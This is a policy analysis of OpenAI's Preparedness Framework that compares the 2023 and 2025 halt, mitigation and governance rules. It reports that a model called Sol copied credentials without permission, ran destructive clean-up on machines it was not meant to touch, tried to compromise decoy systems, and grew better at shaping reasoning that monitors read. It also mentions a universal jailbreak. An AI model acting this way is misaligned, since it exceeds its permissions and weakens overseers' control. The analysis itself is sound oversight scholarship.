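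Even on OpenAI's reading, a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy needs safeguards against misalignment. It is less clear that the company broke this rule in July, because the rule covers large-scale internal deployment and the incident happened during an evaluation, which is part of development. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards it was using in production at the time would have prevented the incident, so the evaluation presumably ran without them.

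If so, the High level has a gap. Before deployment, OpenAI requires only security controls for a model at High, yet a model that almost never refuses, like the versions OpenAI uses in its capability tests, may need closer supervision than one in ordinary use. In later tests based on the incident, Sol tried to compromise decoy systems in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its production safeguards.

OpenAI had also seen problems in ordinary internal work. In its GPT-5.6 system card, it estimated that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, and it copied stored login credentials to another machine without permission. In another, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran destructive clean-up on three others. OpenAI attributed such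 behaviour partly to greater persistence. It said the rate was still low and that it had seen no action by Sol that was part of a broader misaligned plan.

Under the framework, a clean record in past deployments supports a claim that a model has good values. Sol's record is weaker than GPT-5.5's, so the case for using it widely inside OpenAI depends more on oversight and limited access. Limited access was the protection that failed in the Hugging Face incident. Oversight was also becoming slightly less certain, because Sol was better than earlier models at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. It still succeeded in only 1.3% of tests with reasoning of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

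## What does the text require when a model reaches Critical?

The 2025 Preparedness Framework places two requirements on OpenAI once a model reaches Critical. The introduction and section 4.2, on judging safeguards, require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development. The table of thresholds commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

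This halt clause covers all three Tracked Categories in almost the same words. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI also commits to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of the framework described the duty to minimize risk during development but didn't mention that the policy could stop a model's training.

### How the two duties fit together

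The duties make most sense as a sequence in which OpenAI specifies the safeguards a Critical model needs, applies them, and only then continues development. Suppose a model reaches Critical on 1 March, and OpenAI finishes specifying the safeguards on 10 March but needs until 1 June to build them. The halt clause alone would let training resume on 10 March, because OpenAI would have specified the safeguards by then. The duty to minimize risk would keep training stopped until 1 June, unless the existing safeguards were good enough.

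Without the halt clause, the SAG could judge a model's safeguards sufficient without comparing them to a written standard. The clause also gives OpenAI a reason to write the standard early, because OpenAI doesn't have to halt under this clause if the standard already exists when a model first reaches Critical.

However, OpenAI set no minimum for what the standard must contain, so even a weak standard would end the halt. The only remaining protection would be the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk, which is as vague at Critical as it is at High.

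The wording for cybersecurity is looser still. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified "safeguards and security controls standards" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had written standards, even if it hadn't chosen any measures to meet them. In the other two categories, it would have to name the measures first. The difference is probably an editing slip, since OpenAI gives no reason to treat cybersecurity more lightly.

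The Preparedness Framework also has no procedure for deciding that a Critical model may resume training. The SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a "proposed deployment", and its three possible findings all concern deployments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the legal-compliance document of May 2026, comes closer, since under it OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. But it repeats the Critical definitions for biology and cybersecurity without the halt clause, and it rules out only deployment when the risk is too high.

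### The missing Critical standard

For High models, OpenAI gives examples of suitable safeguards in an appendix and lists the security practices it requires. It does neither for Critical models, saying only that its approach will need to withstand malicious people and misaligned models.

Making the High standard stricter wouldn't be enough at Critical, because many High safeguards are designed for a product that customers use. OpenAI's examples include releasing a model to gradually wider groups, verifying identities and banning accounts. A model in training has no customers, so the people who might misuse it are employees or intruders.

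The claims OpenAI can make about a misaligned model also become harder to support. OpenAI can hardly argue that a model lacks autonomy if the model is Critical because it can break into hardened systems without human help. A clean record in past deployments is weak evidence about a model still in training, since its behaviour may change before training ends. The most usable claims are that monitors will catch harmful actions in time and that the model lacks the access it needs to do harm.

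The balance would also differ between categories. An unreleased model that could help an expert design a new pathogen is dangerous mainly if someone steals it or an insider uses it, so security controls would matter most. A model Critical in cybersecurity might attack the systems it runs on, and OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls at High, so it would have to write the rest of the Critical standard from scratch.

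### Models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical

In section 4.4, OpenAI requires additional safeguards and security controls during development for models that have reached Critical or "are forecasted to reach" it. The halt clause appears alongside the Critical thresholds, so a forecast alone probably doesn't trigger it.

| Situation | What OpenAI must do | When the duty is met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical | Add safeguards and security controls during development | Not stated |
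| A model reaches Critical and OpenAI has not specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard | Halt further development | When OpenAI has specified them |
| A model reaches Critical, with or without such a specification | Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development | When OpenAI judges the risk low enough |

OpenAI doesn't say how likely or how near the crossing must be to count as a forecast. A 20% chance within a year and a 90% chance within a month call for different responses, but the framework doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't explain what the "additional" safeguards are. They presumably go beyond those for High, but OpenAI had no Critical standard to choose them from.

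OpenAI wrote in the same section that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. That update was meant to supply the missing standard, and if it had come in time, the halt clause might never have mattered. But OpenAI stated only an expectation, with no date, and Astra arrived before the update.

### What "further development" includes

The 2025 framework doesn't define "development". The 2023 definition covers activities that enhance the technology. Under that definition, a halt to development would clearly stop any training meant to make the model more capable, but it is harder to tell whether other work counts as development.

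Evaluation doesn't usually change a model, so on a narrow reading it could continue. Forbidding it would also be odd, because OpenAI needs to test how dangerous the model is and whether its new safeguards work. But the Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation, and a Critical model might do more damage in the same position. A sensible rule would allow evaluation only under safeguards suited to a Critical model, and someone would again need to have decided what those are.

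Safety training changes the model, but if OpenAI had to stop it, the company would be left with a dangerous model that it wasn't allowed to make safer. In its comparison of developers' policies, METR notes that some risks, such as deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developers' aims), can be detected and addressed only during training. METR gives this as a reason not to train without safeguards, but it is also a reason not to ban safety training during a halt. However, safety training overlaps with training that increases capabilities. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, and may also make it better at long tasks.

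The clause also doesn't specify which models OpenAI must stop developing. It could apply only to the model that reached Critical, or also to its successors and other models of similar ability. The difference matters most in self-improvement, where a Critical model can do AI research by itself. If OpenAI stopped training that model but let it keep designing the next one, OpenAI would comply with the narrow reading, but the acceleration it feared would continue.

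Other developers settled some of these questions in the policies that METR quotes. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, says it must pause "further capabilities development of the model" if it can't reach the necessary level of security. That wording would still allow safety training, and it limits the pause to one model. Anthropic's wording is broader in one respect. If the company can't immediately protect a model that needs a higher standard of security, it says it won't train others "with comparable or greater capabilities".

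Anthropic also provided for deleting an existing model's weights if it couldn't adequately reduce the risk of theft in the meantime. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a developer with a Critical model should ideally return to an earlier checkpoint, or delete the model if necessary. OpenAI's halt clause covers only further development. A thief could still take the weights of a model whose training had stopped, so protection against theft depends on the duty to minimize risk.

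OpenAI had to interpret the clause in August 2026, when early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. "Slow down" is weaker than "halt". OpenAI reviewed its workloads one at a time, moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, and continued some training and evaluation that met the new requirements. This was a defensible way to run a dangerous project, but nobody could have predicted it from the clause.

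### Who writes the standard, and where it appears

The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards and controls. OpenAI doesn't say who must specify them or whether the SAG must approve them. Section 4.4 suggests that OpenAI meant to specify them in a new version of the framework, which the SAG would review and the company's leadership would decide on. But specifying them in an internal memo would also satisfy the wording of the clause.

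OpenAI also doesn't have to publish the standard. It promises to release test results and its reasoning for "major deployments", with information about safeguards if a model is beyond High, but a Critical model still in training isn't a deployment. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, but outsiders have no such right. OpenAI did announce Astra's designation, and it released the model two days later. If it had kept the model for internal research, it wouldn't have had to announce the start or end of a halt under the framework.

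This secrecy may sometimes be justified, since a detailed list of security controls could help an attacker. But OpenAI could publish the level of protection it aims for without the details. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the company wrote a demanding standard or only claimed to have one.

The halt clause may also have less legal weight than its wording suggests, because OpenAI left it out of the framework it wrote to comply with California's law. The EU's code of practice is closer to what OpenAI promised. Under the text METR quotes, companies that sign the code may proceed with development only if they have found the risks acceptable, and must also act when they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Unlike OpenAI's halt clause, the code therefore applies before a model becomes too dangerous.

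Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requests risk mitigation but never demands it, because they count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it. By that definition, even the halt clause is a strongly worded request. It is the hardest case for their conclusion because it is an instruction with no stated exceptions, but OpenAI placed it in a column headed "guidelines", and the company's leadership can make decisions without the SAG.

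### How a model could cross the threshold before anyone tests it

Both duties begin when a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI can act only once it has some evidence of this. The framework ties routine testing to deployment, covering any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address.

For a model in training, OpenAI commits to testing "an appropriate checkpoint" if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before external deployment. It doesn't say how often it will test or how much training may happen between tests. OpenAI says more broadly in the introduction that it runs evaluations "during development" as well as before deployment, but the detailed rules don't set a schedule for them.

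Suppose a model trains for 100 days and gains a Critical capability on day 60. If OpenAI forecast nothing unusual and tests the finished model on day 110, the model will have been Critical for 50 days. OpenAI should have had safeguards in place or stopped training for the last 40 days of the run, so it would have broken its own rule without knowing. A research model that OpenAI never intends to deploy could go untested for longer, because no deployment would trigger the routine tests. Such a model is covered only if OpenAI singles it out in a forecast or the SAG resolves an ambiguity by including it.

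The reliance on forecasts is partly circular. OpenAI tests a model early if it expects dangerous capabilities, but early tests are one of the best sources of evidence for that expectation. Stein-Perlman complained that the 2025 framework hardly mentions forecasting, and thought the 2023 version handled it better. OpenAI could instead assume that any more capable successor to a High model might reach Critical in the same category, and test it at regular intervals during training. That would take computing power and staff time, but OpenAI wouldn't need to predict exactly when a capability will appear.

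Stein-Perlman also wanted a safety buffer. Test results give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so a developer should allow for what better prompts and tools might bring out later. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marked the Critical threshold, and such improvements usually added ten points. A model that scored 72 might then already be Critical, and a careful developer would act at 70. A larger buffer could also address the timing problem by covering the progress a model makes between checkpoints.

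By May 2026 OpenAI had adopted something similar. The Frontier Governance Framework says OpenAI uses "appropriate safety margins" and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It doesn't say how large the margins are, and it says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development. If being unable to rule out Critical counts as reaching it, the halt clause should apply from that point. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, 25 days before it made the designation. The 2025 framework doesn't settle which of those dates should start the halt.

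More testing would shorten the delay but couldn't remove it, because some training always happens between tests. This is the practical argument for Mowshowitz's view that pauses and safeguards should come before Critical. Section 4.4 partly addresses this, but only for models whose progress OpenAI predicts.

### Could OpenAI have written the standard in advance?

Critics noticed the missing standard as soon as OpenAI published the framework. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out" its response to Critical capabilities. Mowshowitz objected more strongly. He thought most of the risk lay at Critical and that OpenAI was neglecting it because it assumed such models were still far away. He was "not at all confident" that they were. He knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate, and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed.

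OpenAI's best defence is that nobody can write detailed safeguards for a system that doesn't exist yet. It conceded in the framework that many of the techniques it suggests even for High models need further research. Other developers took a similar position in the policies that METR collected. Anthropic declined to fix thresholds and safeguards for cyber operations in advance because the right ones, it said, weren't yet clear. Google DeepMind expected the concrete measures behind its security levels to "evolve substantially". A detailed list written in April 2025 might well have been out of date by the time Astra arrived. It might also have given OpenAI false confidence, or led it to complete the list without asking whether the measures still worked. OpenAI published its account of containing models during research only in November 2026, after the Hugging Face incident exposed weaknesses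 that a 2025 list could easily have missed.

This defence is convincing about particular measures but much less so about the result they should achieve. G42 describes its highest level of deployment protection as strong enough to resist concerted jailbreak attempts, even those backed by state programmes. Anthropic names the kinds of attacker its security must stop, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and its own employees. Neither company had to predict which techniques would work. OpenAI could likewise have said which attackers a Critical model's security must withstand, how quickly monitors must stop a harmful action, and how much evidence it would need before resuming training.

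The halt clause makes the omission easier to defend. If a company doesn't know how to make a model safe, stopping is a better default than guessing. Microsoft similarly commits to pause until its mitigations are adequate for the risk. If Mowshowitz is right that no adequate safeguards exist, an honest reading of the clause would keep the halt in place until they do.

The clause lets OpenAI put off writing the standard until it already has a Critical model. That is a bad time to write it, because each day of the halt would lose the company money and perhaps its lead over competitors, and the company could end the halt by deciding what counts as enough. The people writing the standard would know much more about the model than anyone did in 2025, but they would also know which requirements it could already meet. Agreeing on an outline in advance and leaving the details open would have kept most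 of the benefit of waiting and reduced the temptation to fit the standard to the model.

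## How did the 2023 rule on further development differ?

Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if the model's risk scored High or below with safety measures in place. This allowed it to continue developing a model that would have scored Critical without those measures. The 2025 framework has no such score and requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections.

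### A score before safety measures and a score after

OpenAI tracked four categories in 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each, a model got two scores on the scale from Low to Critical. The pre-mitigation score described the model without measures to reduce risk, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and the post-mitigation score described it with them. OpenAI planned to run the same tests for both scores, on different versions of the model.

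OpenAI wanted the pre-mitigation score to reflect the "worst known case". It promised to test models without safety training, using prompts written to get the most out of them, and also to test versions fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI ignored the promise about fine-tuning. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, the safety report for a reasoning model released in January 2025, describes milder pre-mitigation models, which were research versions trained to be helpful even when a request would lead to an unsafe answer.

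The two versions of o3-mini could behave very differently. In one test, a model had to order synthetic DNA through a web browser. The research version succeeded 92% of the time and the release version never did, although both found a published Ebola virus sequence 92% of the time. Refusals may explain the difference, but results on these tasks also varied widely between models for no obvious reason. The release version reliably refused to answer long questions about making biological weapons.

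The SAG nevertheless gave both versions the same ratings "to err on the side of caution". It rated them Medium for persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. Based on the release version's answers alone, it could have argued for Low in biology. Less than three months before OpenAI abandoned the second score, the SAG was already reluctant to treat refusals as proof of lower risk.

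A model's overall score was its highest score in any category. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories, so its overall score was Medium.

### What the scores allowed

OpenAI attached three rules, which it called safety baselines, to the scores.

| Score | Consequence under the 2023 framework |
|---|---|
| High or Critical before mitigation | OpenAI must harden its security against theft by the time the model reaches High |
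| Medium or below after mitigation | OpenAI may deploy the model |
| High after mitigation | OpenAI may develop the model further but may not deploy it |
| Critical after mitigation | OpenAI may not develop the model further, except to make it safer |

Security requirements depended on the pre-mitigation score because someone who steals a model can remove its safety training. Deployment and development depended on the post-mitigation score. A model that was High before mitigation could therefore be deployed if mitigations brought it down to Medium, and OpenAI noted that restricting access to trusted parties might be one way to do that.

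None of OpenAI's published ratings reached either limit. The closest case was probably deep research, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in early 2025. The *deep research system card* rates it Medium in all four categories and warns that several biology tests indicate OpenAI's models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, a capability that would have been rated High. The rule on further development, which applied only at Critical, was never tested in practice before OpenAI replaced it.

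### How a Critical model could stay in development

In its introduction, the 2023 framework puts the development rule in one sentence, which mentions only the limit on the post-mitigation score. A fuller explanation later in the document makes the rule more permissive, and in one respect more demanding:

- The duty began when a model reached Critical before mitigation in any category, or when OpenAI forecast that it would.
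- OpenAI had to have mitigations that brought the overall score back to High or below.
- The mitigations had to be in place by the time the model reached Critical.
- Work that made the model safer could continue in any case.
- Work that made it more capable could continue only if OpenAI could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe.

Suppose a model was going to reach Critical in cybersecurity on 1 March. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could have kept training it if mitigations were ready that day and the model scored High with them in place. If the mitigations weren't ready until 1 June, OpenAI would have had to stop making the model more capable for three months, but it could have done safety training during that time. The 2025 halt clause has no exemption for safety training, so it leaves open whether that training may continue.

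Shortly after OpenAI published the 2023 version, Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* to counting mitigations at this level "unless those mitigations are continuous". He considered it unacceptable for a model to spend any time at Critical, even during training, because nobody knows that the training process itself is safe. He would have required OpenAI either to bring the model's underlying capability back down to a solid High, with no substantial risk of reaching Critical again before the next checkpoint, or at the very least to isolate the model and stop enhancing it.

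The rule's deadline partly answers this objection, since on a strict reading, mitigations due "by the time" a model reaches Critical must protect it from then on. But developers usually add refusal training late, after a model has gained most of its abilities. A finished model might score High because it refuses well, even though earlier checkpoints had the same skills and did not refuse.

A related problem is that OpenAI needed a version of the model without mitigations to find the pre-mitigation score. Whenever it had brought a Critical model down to High, it would therefore also have had an unprotected version of that model. The safety of that version depends on who can use it and what it can reach, since refusals don't make it safer. The 2023 framework counted such containment measures as mitigations, but rerunning the capability tests couldn't show how well they worked.

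### The requirement of alignment

For models that were Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. For example, it would need evidence that a model able to break into well-defended systems would not do so on its own initiative.

This was the only sentence in the 2023 safety baselines about a model's own intentions. The requirement depended on the pre-mitigation score, so it applied even if the model reliably refused harmful requests. That was sensible, because a model that refuses to help criminals may still do something harmful that nobody asked for.

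Stein-Perlman found the sentence "very frustrating". OpenAI didn't say how it would tell whether a model met the condition or how certain it had to be. He thought the condition, taken literally, was almost enough to make a model safe but would probably be difficult to meet, and he saw no sign that OpenAI took it seriously. Mowshowitz doubted that the condition made sense in every category. He could imagine a model with Critical knowledge of weapons that was safe as long as nobody asked it about them. But he didn't see how the condition could work for persuasion, because a model that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything is dangerous to everyone who reads its output.

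The exception for explicit instructions is also hard to apply to agents, which often receive a broad goal and choose the steps themselves. If an agent is told to do well in a hacking test and attacks a real company to find the answers, nobody explicitly told it to do that, so it would presumably fail the condition. But the condition offers no protection when someone explicitly asks for the attack, so OpenAI would have had to rely on its other mitigations.

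The 2025 framework addresses misalignment more seriously, with suggested tests and, in cybersecurity, a duty that begins at High. Stein-Perlman considered this "much better" than the 2023 sentence, though he doubted some of the tests. However, the 2023 sentence specified something OpenAI had to show about every Critical model, and the 2025 framework has no requirement that specific for Critical.

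### Testing during training

The 2023 framework also gave more detail about when OpenAI would test. OpenAI promised to run pre-mitigation tests before, during and after training, often enough to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever "effective compute" more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently the training method uses it. Mowshowitz welcomed the promise because Anthropic had committed to testing only at every fourfold increase.

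A doubling rule requires frequent tests at the start of a run and few near the end. In a 100-day run that uses computing power at a steady rate, effective compute doubles between days 25 and 50, and again between days 50 and 100. A model that became Critical on day 60 could go undetected for 40 days, unless OpenAI noticed a change and tested sooner. Even so, an outsider with access to the records could have checked whether OpenAI tested when it had promised to. The 2025 framework has no equivalent schedule. Computing power had become a poorer guide to capability by then, but OpenAI could have chosen another trigger, such as a fixed number of days.

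OpenAI showed how forecasting was supposed to work in an invented example about cybersecurity:

1. Its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. Using the new technique, the team projects that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training.
2. The team asks the SAG to handle the matter urgently. The SAG and the chief executive accept the forecast.
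3. OpenAI doesn't continue to train or develop that model until mitigations will keep it at High or below. It also adds security against "all newly relevant actors" who might steal it.
4. The team tests the model every month with and without mitigations, and concludes that the mitigations are sufficient.
5. An outside auditor confirms this before OpenAI does the work that would take the model to Critical.

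In this example OpenAI acts up to six months before the danger exists, while under the 2025 framework a forecast calls for extra safeguards but probably doesn't trigger the halt. In the first step, the estimate of danger rises without any additional training because someone has found a better way to use the model's existing capabilities.

The fourth step is the weakest because the model hasn't reached Critical at that point. Even a version with no mitigations would score High at most, so the protected version would pass whether or not its protections worked. The team would need to show that the same protections will work once the model is stronger, and no test of the current model can settle that. OpenAI also made the audit conditional on finding "qualified and effective auditors". According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored its broader promise to have independent auditors check its scores,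 and he called the vaguer 2025 wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest".

### Why OpenAI abandoned the second score

The change log of the 2025 framework calls rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". OpenAI doesn't explain the flaw there, but elsewhere in the log it says reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". The old method relied on roughly the opposite assumption, since it measured a model's safety by how much less the model seemed able to do.

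Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about making a biological weapon. After safety training, it answers only four and refuses nearly all the others, but the knowledge is still in the model. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on most of the questions can get most of the 80 answers back. This is a realistic possibility, since the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours.

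The 2023 framework did tell testers to try to get the most out of the protected model too. A tester who did this well would have tried jailbreaks, which would have made the second score more informative. But that score would then have measured how hard the refusals were to break, and the scale from Low to Critical was poorly suited to that. OpenAI had defined those levels by what a model enables people to do, so they don't distinguish between a model that a skilled attacker can break in ten hours and one that takes a thousand.

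Capability tests also miss protections outside the model, such as restricted access, monitoring and the threat of a ban, because these don't change the model's answers. OpenAI had said in 2023 that limiting deployment to trusted parties could count as a mitigation, but doing so would not have changed a model's test score. The method therefore gave too much credit to refusals and none to measures that might matter more.

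In 2023, Mowshowitz saw two further weaknesses. In a sample scorecard, mitigations reduced a model's political persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. He argued that if they did so by making the model refuse political requests, it could still persuade people of everything else. He also worried that OpenAI might adjust a model until it only just passed. On his scale, where Medium is 2 and High is 3, he was comfortable with a deployed model at a robust 2.0 but not with one that mitigations had brought down to 2.9.

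In 2025 OpenAI separated capability from residual risk, which the old scores had combined. A model's level depends only on its capability, meaning what it can do when it hardly ever refuses. Residual risk is the chance of severe harm that remains in a particular deployment once safeguards are in place. A Critical model stays Critical however good its safeguards are, but its residual risk may be low in an isolated laboratory and high in a public product.

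OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes two partial exceptions, filtering a model's training data and "unlearning", which tries to erase specific knowledge. If these work, they make the model less capable. This may be why OpenAI wrote "generally", and it is close to what Mowshowitz wanted when he asked for the capability itself to be reduced.

Separating capability from residual risk clearly improves how OpenAI reasons about risk, because the company can now call a model safer without treating it as less capable. However, OpenAI defined levels only for capability, so residual risk has no scale on which to set a limit.

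### Three invented models under both versions

Three hypothetical OpenAI models show how the 2023 and 2025 versions differ. All three have dangerous cybersecurity skills, and each is at the same level under both versions, although the wording of the thresholds changed. The first is High, and its strong refusals lower its score to Medium. The second is Critical, and its refusals lower its score to High. The third is the same as the second, except that a capable thief could steal its weights.

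| Model | 2023: deployment | 2023: further development | 2025: deployment | 2025: further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, refusals bring it to Medium | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Allowed, with High security controls |
| Critical, refusals bring it to High | Not allowed | Allowed, with evidence of alignment and hardened security | Allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical protections, then allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
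| Critical, refusals bring it to High, weights could be stolen | Not allowed | OpenAI has broken its security rule, but that rule doesn't order a halt | Allowed only if the risk, including from theft, is sufficiently minimized | Same halt, and OpenAI must also specify security controls |

For a model that reaches High, the 2025 framework requires stronger evidence that safeguards work. Refusing direct questions is no longer enough, so OpenAI must show that the refusals withstand jailbreaks or that something else, such as monitoring, would stop an attacker. OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, at least on the plain reading of the cybersecurity entry, whereas in 2023 it needed evidence of alignment only at Critical. But the required level of protection is less definite. In 2023 safeguards had to bring the risk down to Medium, and now the SAG and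 the company's leadership decide how much protection is sufficient.

The rules changed most for the Critical model with secure weights. The 2025 framework is stricter about developing it, because refusals don't change the model's level and OpenAI must stop development until it has specified Critical protections. Once it has, it must still minimize the remaining risk. The 2023 rule would have let OpenAI keep developing a model whose remaining risk was High, even though OpenAI considered that level too dangerous for release.

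The 2025 framework could be looser on deployment. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI couldn't release a model that was still at High after mitigation. Under the 2025 framework, it could release the same model if it had good enough monitoring and restricted access to trusted customers. That might be entirely reasonable, because those protections are real even though the old tests couldn't detect them. But nobody can tell from the text alone whether OpenAI may release the model. OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical for cybersecurity, and didn't have to show that the remaining risk was Medium. The 2023 rule would have required OpenAI to show this whether Astra had started at High or at Critical.

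The model with exposed weights best shows why the old second score was inadequate. A thief can train the refusals away, so a score of High describes a version the thief has no reason to use. In 2023, OpenAI dealt with theft in a separate rule and promised to have its security ready by the time a model reached High. If the security had not been ready, OpenAI would have broken that promise, but only its general commitment not to continue unless it was reasonably sure of safety would have required it to stop. The 2025 framework is stricter here because it makes security controls part of the condition for ending the halt.

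Yet the 2023 version was more specific about which attackers the security should stop, which the 2025 framework doesn't say. The 2023 cybersecurity example refers to every newly relevant attacker, and an example about a model with High persuasion risk mentions foreign disinformation groups. The 2025 framework would also let OpenAI resume training while the weights were still exposed, unless the duty to minimize risk required the halt to continue.

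### What OpenAI lost with the numbered ceiling

Under the 2023 ceiling, the SAG first had to judge how dangerous a model was with its protections in place, and the rule then determined what OpenAI could do. A member who thought the remaining risk was High could object to a release by citing a sentence in the framework. Under the 2025 framework, the same member has to argue that the safeguards aren't sufficient, though no text defines "sufficient", and perhaps with a launch date approaching.

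The 2023 rules also let outsiders check OpenAI's decisions against its published ratings. OpenAI's public page for o3-mini listed four ratings, with the rules for deployment and further development directly underneath. A reader could compare the three Mediums and one Low with the limit for deployment and conclude that OpenAI had followed its rule. The reader had to trust the ratings, but not OpenAI's interpretation of them. Capability levels under the 2025 framework don't allow the same check, since a High or Critical label is compatible with either releasing a model or holding it back.

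But the 2023 limit was less firm than it looked. The SAG reached its scores by judgement, and the company's leadership could make decisions without the SAG, as it still can. The old limit was also only a request by the strict standard of Coggins and colleagues. A precise rule that depends on a misleading test can be worse than a vague one, because people may stop looking for problems once a model has passed.

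That is a good reason to replace the test, but OpenAI could have kept a ceiling. It could have defined a few levels of residual risk, based for example on how long skilled attackers need to break the safeguards, and set one limit for deployment and another for development. These levels would have been rough, as were the capability levels it kept, but they would have been based on better evidence than a second round of capability tests.

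The 2023 ceiling also never limited how capable a model could become. OpenAI could have continued strengthening a Critical model indefinitely as long as its mitigations kept pace, and the 2025 framework allows the same once the halt is over. In 2026 OpenAI began to propose a different kind of rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply to models below Critical, which the 2023 and 2025 development rules cover only if OpenAI forecasts that they will reach Critical.

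OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on educational technology, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is too harsh on the idea of limiting capability itself, which would be a stronger restriction than anything in either framework. But OpenAI describes the limits as "evolving" and again does not define what counts as sufficient, whereas in 2023 it named the level at which it would have to stop.

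## Who decides, and when can the requirements be relaxed?

The chief executive decides questions that the 2025 framework leaves open, such as whether safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the chief executive, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. All three have the same powers over High and Critical models, so releasing a Critical model doesn't need approval from anyone more senior or more independent.

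### The advisory group and the chief executive

OpenAI's chief executive, or their designee, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. If the chair considered a model's safeguards adequate, the group could recommend release even if most members disagreed. OpenAI wants regular appointments to bring in fresh perspectives, but they also give members a reason to avoid findings the chief executive won't like, whether or not anyone has lost a seat over one.

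The leadership can also decide without the SAG, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". As written, this rule applies to any model at any time. It prevents a slow or divided group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review. OpenAI could have solved that problem with a deadline instead, and it already has a fast track for risks that develop rapidly.

The framework is less clear about what the chief executive may do after rejecting that advice. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, but the appendix lets the leadership accept "any residual risks". On a strict reading, the chief executive may disagree with the SAG about whether the safeguards are sufficient, but may not release a model they consider inadequately protected. On a loose reading, the chief executive may accept whatever risk is left.

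The strict reading fits the rest of the document better, but outsiders couldn't tell which reading OpenAI had followed. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, but not the SAG's recommendation, so the public might never learn of any objection the group made.

### The board

Within OpenAI, only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can order a different course, but a model doesn't need the committee's approval beforehand. Reversing a decision later works reasonably well for a model on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but it helps little once someone has stolen the weights or the model has broken into another organisation's systems.

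Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board is a robust check. They point to its failed attempt to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account in 2023, when it dismissed him and took him back within days. They also say that Altman co-leads the safety committee, but this is out of date. He left it in September 2024, when OpenAI reorganised it under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

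California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after signing an agreement on security. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. Because the agreement is binding, OpenAI can't abolish that review just by rewriting its own policy.

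OpenAI's leadership can change most of the Preparedness Framework through the process it uses for decisions about models, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a proposal and the leadership decides. A chief executive who found a threshold inconvenient could override it once or change it for every later model, subject to the board.

### When another developer is less careful

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements because of what a competitor does. Its marginal-risk clause covers the possibility that another frontier developer will develop or release a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

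- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
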